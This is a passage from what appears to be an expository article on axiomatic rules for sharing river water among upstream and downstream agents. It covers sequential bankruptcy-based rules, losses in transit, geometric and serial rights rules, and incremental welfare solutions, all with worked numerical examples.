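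Ansink and Weikard object that this approach treats the inflows and the order of the agents only as physical limits. Two agents with equal claims would get equal shares whenever the river allows it, even if most of the water entered at one of them. But sequential sharing rules also treat inflows unevenly. Agent 4's inflow counts entirely towards its own claim, while agent 1 must share its inflow with every agent downstream.

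"No advantageous downstream merging" requires that if the last two agents present themselves as one, with their inflows and claims combined, the shares of the agents above stay the same. Applying the axiom repeatedly allows everyone below agent i to be treated as a single claimant. The axiom protects upstream agents from the effects of downstream mergers and splits, whether strategic or accidental. When South Sudan separated from Sudan in 2011, for example, the White Nile gained a claimant below Uganda, and it would be odd if Uganda's share changed for that reason alone.

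The drawback is that the number of downstream agents no longer matters. Suppose 100 units enter at the top of a river with five farms, and each farm claims 50. If the water were pooled, any of the four rules would give each farm 20. The sequential versions give very different results.

| Two-claimant rule | Farm 1 | Farm 2 | Farm 3 | Farm 4 | Farm 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
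| Constrained equal awards | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 0 | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Talmud | 25 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

With constrained equal awards, the top farm gets as much as the other four together, because those four count as one claimant. With constrained equal losses, counting them as one hurts the top farm, which bears as large a loss as the other four combined until its claim runs out. The proportional rule avoids the problem because it gives each claimant the same fraction of its claim however the claims are grouped. Ansink and Weikard prove that when all the water enters at agent 1, the sequential version of the proportional rule gives the same shares as the ordinary one. The merging axiom is therefore much easier to accept with the proportional rule than with the other three.

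A state that regards the water on its territory as its own can also object that the procedure takes its property and gives it to others. Ansink and Weikard reply that overlapping claims show that nobody has a settled right to the water yet, and that the rule creates the rights. They leave the reader to decide whether to accept this reading. Anyone who accepts absolute territorial sovereignty will think the procedure is wrong from its first step.

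### Which properties carry over

A sequential sharing rule solves a two-claimant bankruptcy problem at each agent. Ansink and Weikard show that it inherits monotonicity in claims, monotonicity in resources and scale invariance from the bankruptcy rule it uses. All four bankruptcy rules have these properties, so their sequential versions do too.

Claims monotonicity means that an agent is never worse off with a larger claim. When agent i's claim rises, so does the excess claim that every agent above it faces. More water then reaches agent i, and it can also demand a larger part of that water. If agent 2 raises its claim from 10 to 30, the proportional version increases its share from 6.1 to 16.3, and the other three agents all receive less. Under taking in turn, agent 2's gain from the same change came entirely out of agent 4's share.

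The drawback is that agents can gain by exaggerating their claims. If agent 4 claimed 900 instead of 90, agent 1's share would drop from 28.6 to 4.2. The model takes claims as given and does not prevent this. An arbitrator could cap each claim at the total inflow at or upstream of the agent, since no division could give it more. Agent 4's claim would then count as 110, and agent 1 would get 25. Constrained equal awards and the Talmud rule ignore any part of a claim that exceeds the estate, but the proportional rule does not.

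Resource monotonicity means that if more water enters anywhere, no agent gets less. If agent 2's inflow rises from 10 to 30, the proportional division becomes (33.3, 7.7, 15.8, 73.2). Even agent 1 gains, although the extra water enters below it, because the agents downstream now need less of its water. Likewise, a drought at the bottom of the river reduces the shares at the top, so sequential sharing rules violate upstream invariance. If agent 1's inflow drops from 80 to 50, the division becomes (17.9, 4.2, 9.6, 48.3), whereas under taking in turn agent 1 would still have its full 50. The agents all lose the same proportion of their original shares only when all the water enters at the top.

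Scale invariance now covers claims as well as inflows, so it doesn't matter whether the parties measure water in cubic metres or acre-feet.

Consistency is harder to define on a river. Under a consistent bankruptcy rule, a creditor can take its share and leave, and applying the rule again to the remaining money gives the others the same shares as before. When an agent leaves a river with its share, someone has to decide whose inflow supplied that share. This is easy for agent 1, because the water it leaves behind joins agent 2's inflow. But if agent 3 takes its 13.1 units and leaves, the arbitrator must reduce agent 1's inflow from 80 to 70.7 and agent 2's from 10 to 8.2, and raise agent 4's from 10 to 18, to reproduce the other three agents' shares. Ansink and Weikard prove that suitable inflows always exist if the two-claimant rule is monotonic in claims and resources. This form of consistency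 is weaker than the one in bankruptcy because the new inflows are chosen to reproduce the original shares.

Sequential sharing rules can have problems when water arrives after the division. Suppose 20 extra units enter at agent 4. If the agents redo the division with the new inflow, the proportional version gives (33.3, 7.1, 14.9, 74.7). If they keep their shares and divide only the extra water, agent 4 gets all of it, which gives (28.6, 6.1, 13.1, 82.2). Redoing the division gives agent 1 a larger share, but agent 1 can't recover water it has already let past.

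The River Composition axiom requires the two methods to agree. According to E-IR's article *Axiomatic Solutions to Transboundary River Conflicts*, only the rule based on the Harmon doctrine satisfies it, and the sequential rules built on the four bankruptcy rules do not. A treaty that uses one of the sequential rules should therefore specify whether the parties will recalculate their shares when the flow changes.

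### Starting from the bottom

The division can also start at the downstream end of the river. In *Sequential bankruptcy problems*, Estévez-Fernández, Giménez-Gómez and Solís-Baltodano (2019) divide the inflows one at a time, starting with the last, each among all the agents it can reach. The last inflow can only go to agent n. The one before it goes to agents n − 1 and n, with agent n's claim reduced by what it has already received. This continues up to agent 1's inflow, which all the agents can share. Each agent is a separate claimant at every step, so the downstream agents don't have to be merged into one.

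Their model also allows several users at the same place, such as a town, its farms and its factories. For example, suppose inflows of 6, 5 and 3 enter at the top, middle and bottom of the river. Users A and B at the top claim 2 and 3, users C, D and E in the middle claim 1, 2 and 3, and user F at the bottom claims 5. Under constrained equal awards, F first takes the bottom inflow of 3 and still needs 2. The middle inflow gives C its 1 unit and D, E and F 1.33 each. The top inflow is then divided among A, B, D, E and F, whose claims are still unmet.

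| Direction | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the bottom up | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1 | 2 | 2.89 | 5 |
| From the top down | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Only the split between A, B and E changes. From the top down, A and B compete with a single claimant who needs 3 units, and each of the three gets 2. From the bottom up, E first gets a share of the middle inflow and then competes with A and B as an equal for the top inflow.

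The proportional rule gives the same division in both directions. Going up the river, the claims still unmet at or below agent k add up to c_k + c_Dk when the division reaches agent k's inflow. That inflow therefore pays off the fraction

f_k = e_k / (c_k + c_Dk)

of each of them. Agent i can draw on inflows 1 to i, so the unmet fraction of its claim is (1 − f_1)(1 − f_2)...(1 − f_i). Working down the river leads to the same product. In the claims example, the four fractions are 0.571, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.111. Agent 2 is left with 0.429 × 0.9 = 0.386 of its claim unmet, so it gets 61.4 percent of it, as before. Since no factor exceeds 1, the proportional version never pays an agent a smaller fraction of its claim than it pays anyone upstream.

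For the other rules, the direction matters. Estévez-Fernández and colleagues show that working from the bottom up preserves equal treatment of equals. They count two agents as equals if they have the same claim and the same total amount of water can reach each of them. Suppose 9 units enter at a middle location, where two farms claim 3 and 4, and no water enters anywhere else. Two farms at the bottom claim 1 and 3. The two farms that claim 3 are equals. Constrained equal awards gives the middle one 3 units and the bottom one 2 when applied from the top down, but gives each 2.67 when applied from the bottom up.

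When everyone is counted separately, merging or splitting claimants can change how much water they receive, which the merging axiom was meant to prevent. On the river with five farms that each claim 50, constrained equal awards from the bottom up gives each farm 20. If the last two farms merge, there are four claimants and each gets 25, so the merged farm receives 25 instead of the 40 that the two farms received together. A downstream country could gain by listing each of its provinces as a separate claimant. The parties must therefore agree at the start on who counts as a claimant.

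Estévez-Fernández and colleagues also identify axioms that single out particular rules. From the bottom up, for example, constrained equal awards is the only rule that satisfies three conditions:

- Equals get equal treatment.
- The part of a claim that exceeds the water available to the agent has no effect.
- The agents can first divide the water from the lower part of the river, and then divide the rest according to their reduced claims, without changing the result.

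The last of these is a limited form of River Composition. It covers water that arrives further up the river after the agents have divided the water below, but not extra water at the bottom.

Another method in the same paper first divides all the water among the locations, then divides each location's share among its users. It caps each location's claim at the total inflow at or above it, but the resulting division can still be infeasible. With one user at each of three locations, inflows of (2, 0, 10) and claims of (5, 5, 20), the capped claims are 2, 2 and 12. Constrained equal awards then gives (2, 2, 8), which allocates 4 units to the first two users when only 2 enter above the third.

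### Water lost on the way

So far, every unit that an agent lets past has reached the next agent. In a real river or canal, some of it evaporates or seeps into the ground. Ansink and Weikard (2026), in *Claims on What Remains*, study a river in which all the water, E, enters at agent 1 and a fixed fraction λ of whatever flows on is lost between each agent and the next. Only 1 − λ of the water survives each step, so delivering one unit to agent i takes 1/(1 − λ)^(i−1) units at the source. A division is feasible if

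x_1 + x_2/(1 − λ) + ... + x_n/(1 − λ)^(n−1) ≤ E.

If a tenth of the water disappears at each step, delivering a unit to the tenth agent takes about 2.6 units at the source.

Their rules multiply the claims by a constant factor γ for each step downstream. The weighted claims are c_1, γc_2, γ²c_3 and so on, and every agent gets the same multiple of its weighted claim, as large as the water allows:

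x_i = γ^(i−1) c_i σ, where σ = E / [c_1 + c_2 γ/(1 − λ) + ... + c_n (γ/(1 − λ))^(n−1)].

Ansink and Weikard call these rules geometric. They differ from Martínez and Moreno-Ternero's geometric rules, which ignore claims.

Four axioms lead to this form.

- No-loss proportionality: if no water is lost, neighbouring agents get shares in proportion to their claims.
- Equal treatment of equal neighbours: if two neighbours have equal claims, the ratio of their shares is the same wherever they are on the river.
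- Loss-claim separability: the ratio between any two neighbours' shares is the ratio that their claims alone would give, multiplied by the ratio that the loss alone would give.
- Scale efficiency: no feasible division gives every agent the same multiple, greater than 1, of its current share.

Suppose agent 2 claims twice as much as agent 1, and that with equal claims the loss would make agent 2's share half of agent 1's. Separability then requires equal shares, since 2 × 1/2 = 1. In general, agent i+1's share is γc_{i+1}/c_i times agent i's, and multiplying these ratios down the river gives the geometric weights. Scale efficiency then fixes σ.

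No-loss proportionality is the most demanding of the four because it assumes the proportional rule. Someone who would use constrained equal awards to divide a river without losses has no reason to accept the result. Equal treatment of equal neighbours is plausible as long as the loss is the same at every step. Scale efficiency prevents water from going unused but allows any amount to be lost on the way.

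The axioms don't determine γ. Ansink and Weikard offer two further principles, each of which does:

- Impartiality requires that agents with equal claims receive equal amounts of water, wherever they are. This gives γ = 1, so everyone gets the same fraction of its claim.
- Equal access requires that agents with equal claims get equal amounts measured at the source. This gives γ = 1 − λ, so each agent bears the loss on the way to its own location.

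In their example, 5 units enter at the top, and half of the water passed downstream is lost. The upstream user claims 2 units and the downstream user claims 4. Meeting both claims would take 2 + 4/0.5 = 10 units, twice what is available. With γ = 1, each user gets half of its claim, so the division is (1, 2), and the upstream user passes on 4 units so that 2 arrive. With γ = 0.5, the users share the 5 units at the source in proportion to their claims, so their shares are 1.67 and 3.33. Half of the downstream user's share is lost on the way, so the division is (1.67, 1.67).

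| Factor γ | Upstream user | Downstream user | Lost | Fractions of claims met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% and 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 83% and 42% |
| 0.375 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 100% and 38% |

Moving from equal access to equal delivered water takes 0.67 units from the upstream user and gives the downstream user only 0.33. Ansink and Weikard's argument for doing so anyway comes from John Rawls. Nobody chooses a place on a river, so people who didn't yet know their own place might agree that it shouldn't affect how much water they get. The argument for equal access is that each user has the same claim on the source, and the upstream user did not cause the loss. The last row of the table shows the lowest factor that respects the claims, 0.375. Below that, the upstream user would get more than the 2 units it asked for, so whoever applies the rule has to check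 for this.

The two principles also differ in who gains from repairing the canal. Suppose lining it cuts the loss from a half to a quarter. With equal delivered water, the shares rise from (1, 2) to (1.36, 2.73), so both users have a reason to help pay. With equal access, only the downstream user's share rises, to 2.5, while the upstream user's stays at 1.67.

Losses are rarely the same at every step, because distances, soils, shade and temperature vary. Ansink and Weikard show how to adapt equal access to this. The shares become proportional to s_i c_i, where s_i is the fraction of the source water that would reach agent i if nobody upstream took any. These weights follow the actual losses along the river and are no longer geometric. Tributaries are harder to handle, and the model leaves them out by assuming that all the water enters at the top. A unit that joins halfway down travels a shorter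 distance to the last agent than a unit from the source, so the two are no longer interchangeable, and the single feasibility condition above no longer applies.

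## Dividing rights by where the water enters

Every rule in the previous section uses the agents' claims, and on some rivers the parties will not accept each other's claims. Inflows are easier to agree on because gauges can measure them. The rules of Martínez and Moreno-Ternero use only the inflows and the order of the agents.

In *Fair allocation of riparian water rights*, published in 2025 as *The Allocation of Riparian Water Rights*, Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2024) argue that an arbitrator should first assign rights without considering preferences, then let the holders trade them, as in emissions trading, where a government hands out permits that companies buy and sell. To allocate the water directly to its best use, an arbitrator would need every agent's benefit function, which may be private information. In a market, each agent only has to decide whether to buy or sell at a given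 price. Neither version of the paper models the market, so the rules determine only the rights each agent starts with.

### The rules

R_i(e) is agent i's right when the inflows are e = (e_1, ..., e_n), and E_i is, as before, the water present at agent i.

- No-transfer rule: every agent has a right to its own inflow, so R_i(e) = e_i.
- Full-transfer rule: agent n has a right to all the water and the others have no rights.
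- Geometric rule: every agent except the last keeps the same fraction γ of the water present, so R_i(e) = γE_i, and agent n keeps all of E_n.
- Geometric rule with a fraction for each agent: R_i(e) = α_iE_i, with α_n = 1.
- Serial rule: each agent shares its inflow equally with all the agents below it, so R_i(e) = e_1/n + e_2/(n − 1) + ... + e_i/(n − i + 1).

The geometric rule is the same as the no-transfer rule when γ = 1 and the full-transfer rule when γ = 0.

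The claims example has inflows of (80, 10, 10, 10). With γ = 1/2, agent 1 keeps 40 and passes on 40. Agent 2 then has 50, keeps 25 and passes on 25. Agent 3 has 35, keeps 17.5 and passes on 17.5, so agent 4 gets 27.5, including its own inflow of 10. Under the serial rule, each agent gets 20 of agent 1's 80 units, agents 2 to 4 each get about 3.3 from agent 2's inflow, and agents 3 and 4 each get 5 from agent 3's.

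The serial rule is also a geometric rule with a different fraction for each agent, here 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Agent 2, for example, has 70 units at its location and keeps a third of them, or 23.3.

| Rule | Doctrine | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No-transfer | Absolute territorial sovereignty | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Geometric, γ = 1/2 | Limited territorial sovereignty | 40 | 25 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
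| Serial | Territorial integration of all basin states | 20 | 23.3 | 28.3 | 38.3 |
| Egalitarian full-transfer | Unlimited territorial integrity | 0 | 26.7 | 31.7 | 51.7 |
| Full-transfer | Unlimited territorial integrity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 110 |

Unlimited territorial integrity appears twice because Martínez and Moreno-Ternero read it differently in the two papers. The full-transfer rule leaves agents 2 and 3 with nothing, which is odd because the doctrine entitles them to the flow from upstream. In the 2024 paper, each agent instead divides its whole inflow equally among the agents below it, and only the last agent keeps its own.

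Limited territorial sovereignty does not determine γ, and the agents would prefer different values. With these inflows, agent 1 does best with γ = 1 and agent 4 with γ = 0. Agent 2's right is 90γ − 80γ², which is largest when γ is about 0.56, and agent 3 would choose about 0.42.

The serial rule fits its doctrine less naturally. If the river belongs to all the states together, each might expect an equal share, and an equal split of 27.5 each is feasible here. But the serial rule gives agent 1 only 20 because of upstream invariance, the axiom that agent 1's right may not depend on inflows further down. If nothing entered below agent 1, an equal split of its 80 units would give it 20, so it must also get 20 when another 30 units enter downstream.

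These rules avoid the problem that sequential sharing rules have with late water. Each right is a sum of fixed fractions of the inflows, so dividing extra water separately gives the same result as recalculating all the rights. If agent 1's inflow falls from 80 to 50, the geometric rule with γ = 1/2 reduces the four agents' rights by 15, 7.5, 3.75 and 3.75, while the serial rule reduces each by 7.5.

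### Rights that an agent does not need

Agent 2 claims only 10 units, but it has a right to 25 under the geometric rule and 23.3 under the serial rule. Ansink and Weikard's sequential sharing rules never give an agent more than it claims, so they could not produce this result. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero leave agents to trade any surplus. Under the geometric rule, agent 2 has 15 units to spare and agent 4 is 62.5 units short, so agent 2 could sell its spare water to agent 4 by letting it flow past.

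Agent 2 could also sell rights upstream. It depends on water from agent 1 for 15 of its 25 units, and agent 1, which is 10 units short of its claim, could pay to keep 10 of them. Although water can't flow upstream, a right can be sold upstream as long as enough water enters at or above the buyer. No one else can use agent 4's own inflow.

The law has to allow such sales. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero note that in much of the western United States, users acquire a right to water by using it and lose the right if they stop. Agent 2 could therefore lose its right to the spare 15 units before it found a buyer. Water sold to a distant agent also needs protection along the way, since in the canal game of Holt and colleagues the players between seller and buyer could take it.

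If trade works well, the rule affects who pays whom more than where the water goes. In the money example, all 169 units enter at agent 1 and the efficient plan is (9, 16, 144). If the agents trade at a price of 1/2 per unit, which is what one more unit is worth to each of them under that plan, they reach the plan whatever rights they started with, but their welfare depends on those rights.

| Rule | Rights | Welfare after trade |
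| --- | --- | --- |
| No-transfer | 169, 0, 0 | 89, 8, 72 |
| Geometric, γ = 1/2 | 84.5, 42.25, 42.25 | 46.8, 29.1, 93.1 |
| Serial | 56.3, 56.3, 56.3 | 32.7, 36.2, 100.2 |
| Full-transfer | 0, 0, 169 | 4.5, 8, 156.5 |

Three parties are too few to guarantee that they would settle on this price. If they did, agent 1 would get less under the serial rule than the 39 it would get by ignoring the others and using all the water, so it would need some other reason to accept the rule.

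### The axioms

Martínez and Moreno-Ternero look for axioms that lead to each rule. Some of the axioms refer to the source of a river, which is the most upstream location where water enters, not counting the last location.

- Scale invariance: R(ρe) = ρR(e) for every ρ ≥ 0.
- Upstream invariance: if e and e′ differ only in agent i's inflow, then R_k(e) = R_k(e′) for every k < i.
- Partial-implementation invariance: R_j(e) = R_j(0, ..., 0, E_i, e_{i+1}, ..., e_n) for every i and every j ≥ i. If the agents above i take their shares and the rest of their water counts as agent i's inflow, the rights of agent i and everyone below it stay the same.
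- Equal sources: if two rivers have sources s and s′ with the same inflow, then R_s(e) = R_s′(e′).
- Neutrality: if water enters only at agent i, and i < n, then R_i(e) = [R_{i+1}(e) + ... + R_n(e)]/(n − i). The source gets the average of what the agents below it get.
- Downstream impartiality: if only agent i's inflow rises, so that e becomes e′, then R_k(e′) − R_k(e) = R_l(e′) − R_l(e) for any two agents k and l below i with equal inflows.

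Dietzenbacher, Tamura and Thomson (2023) introduced partial-implementation invariance for bankruptcy problems in *Partial-implementation invariance and claims problems*. The property is closely related to consistency, but creditors who collect early stay in the problem with claims of zero instead of leaving it. The other creditors' shares must not change.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate of 200. One old rule pays creditors in full in order of arrival until the money runs out, then averages each creditor's payment over all possible orders. It gives them 33.3, 83.3 and 83.3. If the second creditor collects her 83.3 and the others apply the rule again to the remaining 116.7, the first creditor gets 50, so she would have a reason to delay until the second has been paid.

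On a river, the agents furthest upstream collect first. With γ = 1/2, once agent 1 in the claims example has taken its 40 units, the river left for the others has inflows of (0, 50, 10, 10). The geometric rule again gives them 25, 17.5 and 27.5. Collecting in this order also avoids the difficulty with consistency, since nobody has to decide whose inflow supplied a departing agent's share.

### Why the water present is all that matters

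Upstream invariance and partial-implementation invariance together nearly determine the form of the rule. Take any agent i other than the last. By partial-implementation invariance, its right is the same as on a river where nothing enters above it and E_i units enter at its own location. By upstream invariance, its right is still the same if we then set all the inflows below it to zero. Therefore

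R_i(e) = R_i(0, ..., 0, E_i, 0, ..., 0).

Only E_i can vary on the right-hand side, so agent i's right is some function α_i(E_i) of the water that reaches it. The last agent gets whatever is left.

Each agent can have a different function, and it doesn't have to be a fixed fraction. An agent could keep the first 10 units and half of anything more. Taking in turn also has this form if we hold the claims fixed, since each agent keeps everything up to its claim and nothing beyond it. Scale invariance, which requires for example that doubling the water doubles the right, excludes such thresholds, so agent i keeps the same fraction α_i of any amount.

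Each further axiom then fixes the fractions:

- Equal sources: the fraction α_i is what agent i gets when one unit enters at its location and none elsewhere. Agent i is then the source, so the axiom makes all the fractions equal.
- Neutrality: if r units enter only at agent i, the n − i agents below get r − α_i(r) in total. Setting α_i(r) equal to their average gives α_i(r) = r/(n − i + 1), which is the serial rule. This works without scale invariance.

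The theorems also hold in the other direction, so each set of axioms is satisfied by exactly the rules beside it.

| Axioms | Rules |
| --- | --- |
| Upstream invariance, partial-implementation invariance, scale invariance | Geometric, with a fraction for each agent |
| The same three and equal sources | Geometric, with one fraction |
| Upstream invariance, partial-implementation invariance, neutrality | Serial |

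Partial-implementation invariance assumes that an agent has the same rights to water arriving from upstream as to water entering on its own territory. A state might accept sharing the water its neighbours let past but insist on keeping all of its own inflow. No geometric rule with fractions below 1 allows for that distinction.

### Doubts about equal sources

Martínez and Moreno-Ternero themselves question equal sources, because it disregards how many agents live below the source and how much water enters there. Suppose 100 units enter at a single point on a river with ten agents, and γ = 1/2. If the water enters at agent 9, agents 9 and 10 get 50 each. If it enters at agent 1, agent 1 also keeps 50, but nine agents must share the rest, and agents 9 and 10 get only about 0.2 each. In this second case, the serial rule would give each agent 10.

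The geometric rule ignores the number of agents, which has the same advantage here as the merging axiom has for claims. If agent 4 in the claims example split into two countries, the serial rule would cut agent 1's right from 20 to 16. Under the geometric rule, agent 1 would still have 40 if the parties kept γ at 1/2.

*On the fair abatement of riparian pollution* (Martínez and Moreno-Ternero, 2026) applies a similar axiom to pollution permits. If a river has only one polluter, such as a wastewater plant, and society accepts the total amount of pollution, the polluter's quota must not depend on where it is. The quota can be anything from nothing to the whole amount. Equal sources likewise requires a source to keep the same fraction wherever it is, but doesn't specify the fraction.

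Without equal sources, each agent can have its own fraction. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero suggest that the fractions could reflect population or historical use, which the model otherwise leaves out. The axioms don't help to choose the fractions, and for any single year they rule out almost nothing, because any feasible division that uses all the water results from setting α_i = x_i/E_i. For example, taking in turn gives (50, 10, 20, 30) in the claims example, which corresponds to fractions of 0.625, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. So although Martínez and Moreno-Ternero find fractions that reproduce actual water use on the Nile, the fit is no evidence that the countries follow such a rule.

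The fractions affect the allocation only when the inflows change. If agent 1's inflow drops from 80 to 50, the fractions above give (31.3, 7.2, 15.8, 25.8), whereas taking in turn gives (50, 10, 10, 10). A treaty that turns current use into fixed fractions would divide the water in a drought very differently than taking in turn does.

### Sharing equally what an agent passes on

A geometric rule treats agents below a source unequally. If 12 more units enter at agent 1 and γ = 1/2, agents 2, 3 and 4 get 3, 1.5 and 1.5 of those units, although their inflows are equal. This violates downstream impartiality, which Martínez and Moreno-Ternero used in the earlier paper instead of partial-implementation invariance.

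Together with upstream invariance and scale invariance, it leads to rules under which each agent keeps a fixed fraction of its own inflow and divides the rest equally among all the agents below. The fractions can again differ between agents, but adding equal sources makes them the same, which gives averages of the no-transfer and egalitarian full-transfer rules. Adding neutrality gives the serial rule again, and here too scale invariance is not needed.

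With a fraction of one half, the inflows in the claims example give rights of (40, 18.3, 20.8, 30.8), compared with (40, 25, 17.5, 27.5) under the geometric rule. Agent 1's right is the same. Agent 2 still keeps half of its own 10 units, but it gets a third of the 40 units that agent 1 passes on, as do agents 3 and 4, instead of half.

However, the division depends on when the parties calculate it. If agent 1 takes its 40 units first and the others then apply the rule to inflows of (0, 50, 10, 10), agent 2 gets 25 instead of 18.3. Agent 2 would therefore want to recalculate after agent 1 has taken its share, and agents 3 and 4 would resist.

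Few rules satisfy both axioms. One is the no-transfer rule, under which nobody passes anything on. Under the others, the first agent to pass on any water can keep any fraction of what it has, and everyone below it must follow the serial rule. Suppose agent 1 passes some water on. If the agents below have no inflows of their own, downstream impartiality requires that they get equal parts. By partial-implementation invariance, agent 2 must keep a fixed fraction of the water that reaches it, so that fraction must be 1/(n − 1). Agent 3 must then keep 1/(n − 2), and so on. If agent 1 in the claims example keeps half, the division is (40, 16.7, 21.7, 31.7).

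Some states may want their rights to reflect how much water they contribute. The order preservation axiom requires that an upstream agent with at least as much inflow as a downstream agent also gets at least as large a right. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero prove that only the no-transfer rule satisfies this axiom together with scale invariance, upstream invariance and downstream impartiality.

Suppose agent 2 passes on some fraction of its inflow. Let 1 unit enter at agent 1, a very large amount at agent 2, and none at agent n. Agent n's part of agent 2's water then exceeds agent 1's right, which violates order preservation because agent 1 has a larger inflow than agent n. The same argument applies to every agent between agent 1 and agent n, so none of them can pass on any of its inflow. Now let every agent have the same inflow. If agent 1 passed anything on, agent 2 would end up with more than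 agent 1. A state that wants order preservation but rejects the Harmon doctrine must therefore give up one of the other three axioms.

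## Dividing the gains when money can change hands

Water rights set each agent's starting point, but later sales determine how well off each one ends up, and with three agents on a river the price may never settle. An arbitrator may therefore want to set the payments too. The agents then adopt the efficient plan and choose payments that add up to zero. In the money example, 169 units enter at agent 1 and the benefit functions are 3√x, 4√x and 12√x. The efficient plan gives the agents 9, 16 and 144 units, which yield benefits of 9, 16 and 144.

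If agent i is to end up with welfare z_i, it receives

t_i = z_i − b_i(x_i),

where x_i is its water under the efficient plan. These payments add up to zero whenever the z_i add up to 169, so a dispute over fairness doesn't have to affect the use of the water. Taking in turn leaves welfare at (39, 0, 0), so the agents are arguing over a gain of 130.

### A minimum and a maximum for every group

Ambec and Sprumont use the two extreme doctrines to derive limits for every group of agents. Sovereignty sets the minimum at what the group could achieve with its own inflows. Integrity sets the maximum, or aspiration level, at what the group could achieve if nobody outside it used any water. Economists use the term "core" for the set of divisions that meet every group's minimum.

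When agents with benefit functions a√x share E units to maximize their joint benefit, that benefit is √E times the square root of the sum of their a². For agents 1 and 2, it is 13 × √(9 + 16) = 65. The other limits are calculated the same way, except that agents 1 and 3 cannot secure more than 39 together, because agent 2 would take any water that agent 1 sent down to agent 3.

| Group | Minimum | Maximum | Welfare under (39, 26, 104) |
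| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | 0 | 52 | 26 |
| 3 | 0 | 156 | 104 |
| 1 and 2 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 1 and 3 | 39 | 160.8 | 143 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 164.4 | 130 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 169 | 169 | 169 |

For agent 1, for agents 1 and 2, and for all three, the minimum and the maximum are equal. This happens on every river. No water enters above the first j agents, so the water they own is also all the water that could ever reach them. Let v_j be their best joint result. Sovereignty requires their total welfare to be at least v_j and integrity requires it to be at most v_j, so

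z_1 + ... + z_j = v_j for every j.

Subtracting the total welfare of the first j − 1 agents from that of the first j gives agent j's welfare, z_j = v_j − v_{j−1}, with v_0 = 0. This is the downstream incremental solution. In the example, the first agent alone can achieve at most 39, the first two together 65, and all three 169, so welfare is (39, 26, 104).

No other division can respect all the limits, as shown above. This division also has to respect the limits for groups that don't start at the top, such as agents 2 and 3, and the last column of the table confirms that it does here. Ambec and Sprumont prove that it always does when the benefit functions are strictly increasing and strictly concave. The minimums hold because an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. Ambec and Ehlers extend the result to agents who want no more water past some amount.

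### Who pays whom

Agent 1 gets a benefit of 9 from its water and needs a total of 39, so it receives a payment of 30. Agent 2 receives 10, and agent 3 pays 40.

The same payments result from a chain of sales in which sellers charge only for their losses. Suppose agents 1 and 2 trade before agent 3 arrives. Their best joint plan leaves 60.84 units with agent 1 and gives 108.16 to agent 2. Agent 1's benefit falls from 39 to 23.4, so it charges 15.6, and agent 2 has 41.6 − 15.6 = 26 after paying. Agent 3 then buys 51.84 units from agent 1 and 92.16 from agent 2, paying them 14.4 and 25.6, the benefits they lose. Agent 1 has now received 15.6 + 14.4 = 30. Agent 2 has received 25.6 and paid 15.6, for a net receipt of 10.

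Each time a buyer joins at the bottom, the welfare of the agents above stays the same and the newcomer keeps the whole gain.

### Three other solutions

The upstream incremental solution reverses the order, giving each agent what it adds to the best joint result of the agents below it. If w_j is the best joint result of agents j to n using only their own inflows, agent i gets w_i − w_{i+1}. In the money example, agents 2 and 3 have no inflow and can achieve nothing without agent 1, so welfare is (169, 0, 0). Agents 2 and 3 still use their 16 and 144 units, but they pay agent 1 their entire benefit from them.

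Van den Brink and colleagues add a more extreme solution at each end. The downstream solution treats the last agent as the owner of the whole river, so the others have to buy water from it. Agent 3 gets 156, which is what it could get by using all 169 units itself. Agents 2 and 3 together could get 164.4, so agent 2 gets the difference of 8.4, and agent 1 gets the remaining 4.6. Agents 1 and 2 pay agent 3 a total of 12 for the 25 units they use, even though the water enters at agent 1.

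The upstream solution adds the inflows one at a time, going downstream. At each step it divides the water among all the agents, including those further down, to maximize total benefit, and it gives each agent the increase in total benefit from its own inflow. With a single inflow, the payoffs are again (169, 0, 0). The two upstream solutions differ if 25 of the 169 units of inflow move from agent 1 to agent 3. The inflows are then (144, 0, 25), and the efficient plan is still (9, 16, 144).

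| Solution | Welfare with inflows (169, 0, 0) | Welfare with inflows (144, 0, 25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downstream incremental | 39, 26, 104 | 36, 24, 109 |
| Upstream incremental | 169, 0, 0 | 109, 0, 60 |
| Downstream | 4.6, 8.4, 156 | 4.6, 8.4, 156 |
| Upstream | 169, 0, 0 | 156, 0, 13 |

Agent 3 could get a benefit of 60 from its own 25 units without any agreement, and the upstream incremental solution gives it exactly that. The upstream solution gives it only 13, so it would do better to refuse. Its share is so small because agent 1's 144 units already produce 156 when spread over all three agents, and the last 25 units add little. Under the downstream solution, agent 1 would refuse, since it gets 4.6 and could get 36 or 39 by keeping its water. Both incremental solutions always lie in the core when benefits rise with every unit. The upstream and downstream solutions are more extreme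 and can lie outside it.

### Axioms that tell the four apart

Van den Brink and colleagues characterise each solution with axioms about the river itself. Four of the axioms concern the limits on what an agent can get:

- Lower bound: no agent gets less than its benefit from having no water, b_i(0).
- Drought: if no water enters at or above an agent, it gets at most b_i(0).
- No contribution: an agent with no inflow of its own gets at most b_i(0).
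- Weak aspiration: no agent gets more than the benefit it could have if all the river's inflows were available to it.

Each independence axiom requires that an agent's welfare stay the same when either the benefit functions or the inflows change, either upstream or downstream of the agent. All four solutions in the table satisfy efficiency and the lower bound. Each is the only solution that satisfies both of these and the two axioms in the second column of its row.

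| Solution | Singled out by | Also satisfies | Violates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downstream incremental | weak aspiration; independence of downstream benefits | drought; independence of downstream inflows | no contribution; independence of upstream benefits and of upstream inflows |
| Upstream incremental | drought; independence of upstream inflows | no contribution; independence of upstream benefits | weak aspiration; independence of downstream benefits and of downstream inflows |
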